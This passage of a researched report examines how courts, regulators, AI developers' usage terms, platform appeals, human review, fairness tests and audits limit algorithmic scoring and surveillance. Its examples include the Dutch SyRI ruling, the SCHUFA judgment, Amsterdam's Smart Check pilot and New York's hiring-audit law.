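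Since August the Commission's AI Office has also had powers over banned practices, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office is mainly responsible for large general-purpose models and systems built on them. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that complaints about other AI systems go to national authorities, so someone objecting to a city's welfare model would normally have to complain to one in their own country.

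The AI Office has focused on other issues. Euronews reported in October that the first test of the EU's AI rules concerned safety incidents at AI companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). At the national level, Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, including in telemarketing (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Member states compared their experience with banned practices at a meeting on November 18, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

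The ban may have had some effect despite the lack of penalties. Some agencies may have dropped a project or removed a doubtful input on legal advice without the public hearing about it. Others may have kept their systems and decided that the ban did not apply to them, as Denmark's benefits agency did when Amnesty accused it of social scoring.

### What the 2026 law changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left its ban on social scoring unchanged. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or generate child sexual abuse material. These new bans have applied since December 2.

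For scoring, the amendment's more important change is that it delays the AI Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, which are legal but must meet requirements on data quality, transparency and human oversight. The Act classes many systems as high-risk, including credit scoring and systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits. The amendment moved the start date for these rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up their authorities.

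A high-risk system already in use before the new date is generally exempt until its developers change its design significantly. However, if public authorities use the system, they and its developers must comply by August 2, 2030. A welfare office could therefore use an existing risk score for more than three years before having to meet the requirements, unless the score is banned outright.

The duty to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it also starts in December 2027. Until then, people in Europe who object to a score have to rely mostly on data protection and human rights law. The court rulings that have had the clearest effects were based on these older laws.

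### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

SyRI had its own law, which let Dutch agencies pool data on matters such as work, fines, taxes, housing, debts and benefits. When a city and its partner agencies wanted to check an area for fraud, the social affairs ministry linked their files and compared them with a secret risk model to produce a list of people worth investigating. The government did not tell people they were on the list.

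Civil rights groups sued, and on February 5, 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. They objected that the government would not disclose the model or its risk indicators, so nobody could check how the system had reached a result. The government said that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection. The court also saw a risk of discrimination, because the government had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods.

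The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But the ruling applied to only one law, and Rotterdam kept using its own welfare model until 2021. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a law that critics called "Super SyRI". It allows public bodies and some private partners to share data, mainly to fight serious crime.

In another Dutch case, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist called FSV, which recorded signs of possible fraud for about 270,000 people. The regulator found that the list broke data protection law, partly because, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, it had no legal basis and its purpose was poorly defined.

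### SCHUFA and the secret credit score

SCHUFA is Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general explanation but kept the weights of the factors secret.

EU data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. On December 7, 2023, the EU's Court of Justice disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would have no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and the agency would not have to.

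The ruling still allows such credit scores, but they need a legal justification, such as the person's explicit consent, and people must be able to contest them and have a human review the case. This protection weakens as lenders give more weight to other information, and SCHUFA responded that most of its customers do not treat the score as the only deciding factor.

The German government drafted new rules on scoring, but its coalition collapsed before parliament passed them. SCHUFA has since developed a simpler score based on 12 criteria that it explains to consumers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Court of Justice ruled in a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated score. This information can help someone challenge a credit refusal.

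### Glukhin's case against Russia

Nikolay Glukhin won his case but gained little from it. In August 2019 he travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on social media, identified him and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for failing to announce a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

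The police never confirmed that they had used facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights inferred it from how quickly the police found him and from the government's failure to offer another explanation. That inference made the case possible, because people who suspect that a camera identified them can rarely prove it.

On July 4, 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to private life and free expression. It held that using a method as intrusive as facial recognition against him was not "necessary in a democratic society", because his protest was peaceful and the offence was minor, but it didn't reject the technology altogether. The judges also found that Russian law set no clear limits on facial recognition, and warned that its use could discourage other people from protesting.

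Russia had already left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the court, after invading Ukraine in 2022. It had also passed a law against carrying out the court's newer judgments. Moscow went on using the cameras. The ruling is mainly useful in the 46 countries that are still members, where lawyers can cite it against similar systems.

### American health records and immigration enforcement

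Another way to limit profiling is to stop agencies from sharing data. The most important American test concerns Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. In June 2025 the federal health department gave the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, enrolment data from several states. The Associated Press then reported an agreement giving ICE access to the records of all 79 million people in the programme.

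Twenty states sued. They argued that people had given their details to get medical care, and that immigrants would avoid doctors if the data could lead to their arrest. The government replied that immigration law entitled it to the information.

In August 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked ICE from using the data from those states. He ruled mainly on procedural grounds, because both departments had long promised not to use Medicaid data for immigration enforcement and had abandoned that promise without properly considering the consequences.

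The government could fix that problem by explaining its decision, and it did. On December 29, 2025, the judge allowed the health department to share basic details, including addresses, about people in the country unlawfully, because a federal law clearly permits it. He continued to block the department from sharing other Medicaid data, such as medical information, and data about citizens and lawful permanent residents. The new policies did not make clear what else ICE wanted or why.

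The court orders protect a patient's diagnosis but not necessarily their home address. Palantir's ELITE, which shows ICE officers where potential targets may live, needs addresses much more than medical records. The orders also cover only the states that sued.

### When a developer says no

Some AI companies' terms of service forbid customers to use their models for certain kinds of surveillance. A company can enforce these terms by training its models to refuse prohibited requests or by closing accounts. OpenAI closed the accounts of users it linked to Chinese security agencies.

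The US government contested such limits in early 2026, when the Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law was too weak, because agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. The department said that it had no interest in illegal mass surveillance and that a supplier should not decide what the military may lawfully do.

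On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The department also moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which can shut a firm out of defence work. Anthropic sued, and on March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. But on April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation made under a different law while it considered the case.

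OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. After criticism, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. The dispute suggests that a developer can refuse a government and survive, but with serious losses. The government can also look for a supplier with looser terms, so one company's refusal may affect who provides the software more than how the government uses it.

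People can reasonably object to relying on companies for this, because voters did not choose them and the companies can change their terms whenever they like. A law against buying personal data without a warrant would bind every agency and supplier, whichever model they used.

### Where courts are not independent

Most of these measures work only if the government obeys judges. The Dutch government switched off SyRI after losing in a district court, but Russia ignored an international court's ruling. A ban like the EU's would do little in a country where the government controls the regulator, the judges and the press, because nobody could safely use it to challenge the state's systems.

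Central governments in such countries sometimes restrain local officials. Beijing has limited the penalties cities can attach to their scores, and Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities punished the officials behind the red health codes. But these limits protect people only when they suit the leadership. No comparable order restrained the police platform in Xinjiang, which served national policy.

A foreign judgment like Glukhin's still puts the facts on record, which may help someone seeking asylum or a campaign to stop companies from supplying the equipment. Rules on data sharing are less useful, since a government that controls every agency can change or ignore them. It is safer not to collect the data at all, but people can rarely avoid giving it when they need an identity card to buy a train ticket.

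Unlike most limits, those that AI developers set on the use of their models can work without a local court. A Chinese police officer cannot order OpenAI to reopen a closed account, but can switch to an open-weight model, which no developer can cut off.

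## Do appeals, human review and audits correct the errors?

Appeals to online platforms reverse millions of decisions a year, but most people never appeal. Human reviewers often accept a computer's mistakes, although they seem to do better when they have information of their own and the authority to overrule the computer. Fairness tests can find bias, but a model that passes one can still treat people unfairly in real use. New York City's law requiring employers to publish audits of their hiring software has revealed little so far.

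### Appealing to the platform

In December 2025 a photographer from Czechia challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, in which blurring hid the nipples as Meta's rules require. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform must explain why it restricted a post and how the user can challenge the decision. It must also handle complaints itself and, as the European Parliament's written question to the Commission, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), points out, may not decide them by automated means alone. The user can also go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body, an independent organisation that reviews the decision, usually at the platform's expense.

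The photographer went to one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe. It found that Facebook should have kept the photo up for adults, and Meta restored it in March 2026.

Most complaints go no further than the platform. Users appealed 165 million decisions to platforms in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. These platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result. The rate was under 10% at YouTube, 46% at TikTok and over 93% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many led to a reversal.

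As with YouTube's appeals in 2020, these percentages probably overstate how often platforms are wrong, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 50,000 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 5%. If one in 10 users with a wrongly removed post appeals, and one in 200 of the other users does, the platform receives 5,000 appeals from the first group and 4,750 from the second. It would reverse just over half of all appeals, about ten times its real error rate.

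A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, receive more weak complaints or be less willing to admit errors. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for obviously unfounded complaints in those six months, which may discourage some users with a good case from complaining.

### Appealing to an outsider

Very few disputes reach an outside body. Maynard counts 14,989 in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided themselves. When the first of these bodies opened in 2024, most people in the EU did not know they existed, according to *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, an Appeals Centre article in Tech Policy Press.

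Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the newest figures, covering April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes and could accept about half. It made 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average. It could see the content in 2,907 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform was wrong |
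|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In the other 7,378 decisions, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. Meta received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts and supplied the content in fewer than 100. A default decision doesn't show whether the suspension was justified. Such decisions probably explain much of the 85.5% loss rate for platforms in outside disputes in Maynard's data.

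YouTube at first argued that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, as The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reported. The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement.

Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions, so a user who wins a dispute may see no change. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in nearly 90% of cases, TikTok ended up handling content as the Berlin dispute body User Rights recommended, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Some of the writers work for User Rights, but the Appeals Centre describes a similar problem. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on suspected hate speech reported by three campaign groups, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

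### When people check the computer

Many policies rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. It also warns that a reviewer's presence can make a faulty system look safe and help the agency avoid blame. It proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt a system.

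One reason reviewers fail is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount information that contradicts it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this on 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Germany and Italy (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. Some had no help, some got advice from an AI model that ignored gender and nationality, and others got advice from a model that used both and strongly favoured men.

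The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, yet participants followed both models equally often. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Only a few euros were at stake, so the same people might behave differently at work. In interviews, though, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, recommends telling reviewers clearly when to overrule the software and regularly giving them data on their own decisions.

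Small details of the review task can also affect how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to supply the correct figure for each error they reported, so an agency could help its reviewers by making it as easy to reject the software's answer as to accept it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

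Time pressure can make mistakes worse. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make participants follow wrong AI advice more often, but it moved their answers closer to that advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people were less likely to step in when the computer's recommendation was least accurate.

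Overruling an algorithm doesn't always improve the decision. Judges do it often, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in court. Some judges make better predictions than the algorithm. But one study of sentencing found that judges' departures from the algorithm's advice were linked to race, with longer sentences for Black people.

The best evidence that human review can work comes from a randomised trial of 4,681 child protection cases in an American county (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). Teams of social workers decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely the child was to end up in foster care within two years.

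Children whose teams had the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups. Low-scoring Black children faced fewer investigations when teams had the score, but only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly because the law did not allow the county to leave the decision to an algorithm.

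These social workers had information that the algorithm lacked, such as the details of the latest allegation. They discussed each case in teams of about five and were free to ignore the score. The trial didn't test these conditions separately. But the workers had only minutes for each family, so independent information and the authority to overrule the score may matter more than having a lot of time. By contrast, the Dutch officials who checked childcare claims got no explanation of the scores.

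### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing a welfare model called Smart Check in 2019 and tried to make it fair before relying on it. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined the project in detail in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

Caseworkers had been choosing which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Officials wanted a model that would send fewer people to investigators and find a larger share of real errors. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. It left out gender, age and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnic background. The team trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and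 chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact affects the score. Anyone who scored above 0.56 could face an investigation much like Rotterdam's.

The consultancy Deloitte and the city's privacy advisers approved the project, though a council of welfare recipients and their advocates did not. The council persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for the experiment to end, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

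The team also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

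Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to face a needless investigation, so the model looks biased against them. But a larger share of its flags were wrong for Dutch applicants, so it can also look biased against the Dutch. If one group of applicants really does make more errors, equalising one of these measures tends to make another less equal. The city chose to equalise the share of applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, so that needless investigations would burden the groups equally.

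The city tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a real error and more to cases in which such an applicant had done nothing wrong, and it did the reverse for Western applicants. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities, and the city's tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the model became less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked.

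From June to August 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It led to more investigations, not fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others, the reverse of its original bias. The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot. If they didn't, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier work.

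The extra investigations probably occurred because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have corrected for this. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played a part because there were so few applications.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

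People involved in the project draw different lessons from it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the team, points out that the city went back to a process its own tests had found to be biased. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, believes it should never have scored applicants. Even if a model treats migrants fairly on average, he argues, it could be unfair to migrant women. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thinks officials left political questions, such as when profiling is justified, to a technical process. The council first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of work on it.

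Berkers has a strong point, because stopping the model did nothing for the women whom caseworkers wrongly flagged. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Testing the model was also worthwhile, because the corrected version had passed the city's main fairness test, and without a pilot Amsterdam might have introduced a biased system permanently. But more testing would not address de Zwart's objection that a city shouldn't judge people this way at all.

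### Registers and published audits

A public register is meant to show which algorithms a government uses. When Amsterdam entered Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, it described the system's bias analysis as an advantage of the new approach. The pilot later produced different results, which shows how a register entry can become misleading if nobody updates it.

Nobody appears to have measured how complete these registers are. That would require a separate list of every algorithm that agencies use, and such lists rarely exist. The EU's AI Act will require registration of high-risk systems once its delayed rules for them take effect.

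New York City went further with Local Law 144, which has applied since July 2023. Employers who use certain software to select applicants must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. For example, if it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law does not ban software with a lower ratio.

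For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only software that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight would need an audit. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them or kept their audits private.

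New York City relied on complaints to enforce its AI hiring law, but applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. There is still no good evidence on whether the law has reduced discrimination.

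### What outsiders learned only through access

The public has learned little about the most harmful systems from official disclosures. Much of the detail about Xinjiang's police platform and Geedge's contracts came from leaks, and Rotterdam released its training data only by accident. A company that develops fraud models for Denmark's benefits system refused to give researchers details of its contracts, citing confidentiality, according to an account published by the investigative journalism network GIJN.

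Amsterdam let reporters test its system, but privacy law stopped the city from handing over applicants' records. Instead, the reporters wrote the tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as probably the first arrangement of its kind. The reporters had to trust the city's totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, other agencies could use the same method to let outsiders check a model without exposing anyone's records.

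### How strong the evidence is

| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the platform | Strong for individual cases | Few people complain, and platforms judge themselves |
| Outside dispute bodies | Moderate | Platforms can withhold content and ignore decisions |
| Human review | Mixed, with one good field trial | Reviewers often accept wrong advice |
| Fairness tests | Moderate for finding bias, weak for removing it | Results can change in real use |
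| Outside access to models and data | Moderate | Agencies can usually refuse |
| Registers and published audits | Weak | Agencies and employers can leave systems out |

Outsiders' access to these systems depends most on a free press and independent courts. Journalists used public records requests to examine the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, and the Oregon court case revealed how ICE used ELITE. Dispute bodies and audit laws also need a regulator or court that can act against companies that ignore them.

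A government can introduce human review and fairness tests without a free press, but it can then hide the results. It can also offer appeals without independent courts. China, for example, lets firms apply for credit repair. But the applicant then has to rely on the state to correct its own mistake.
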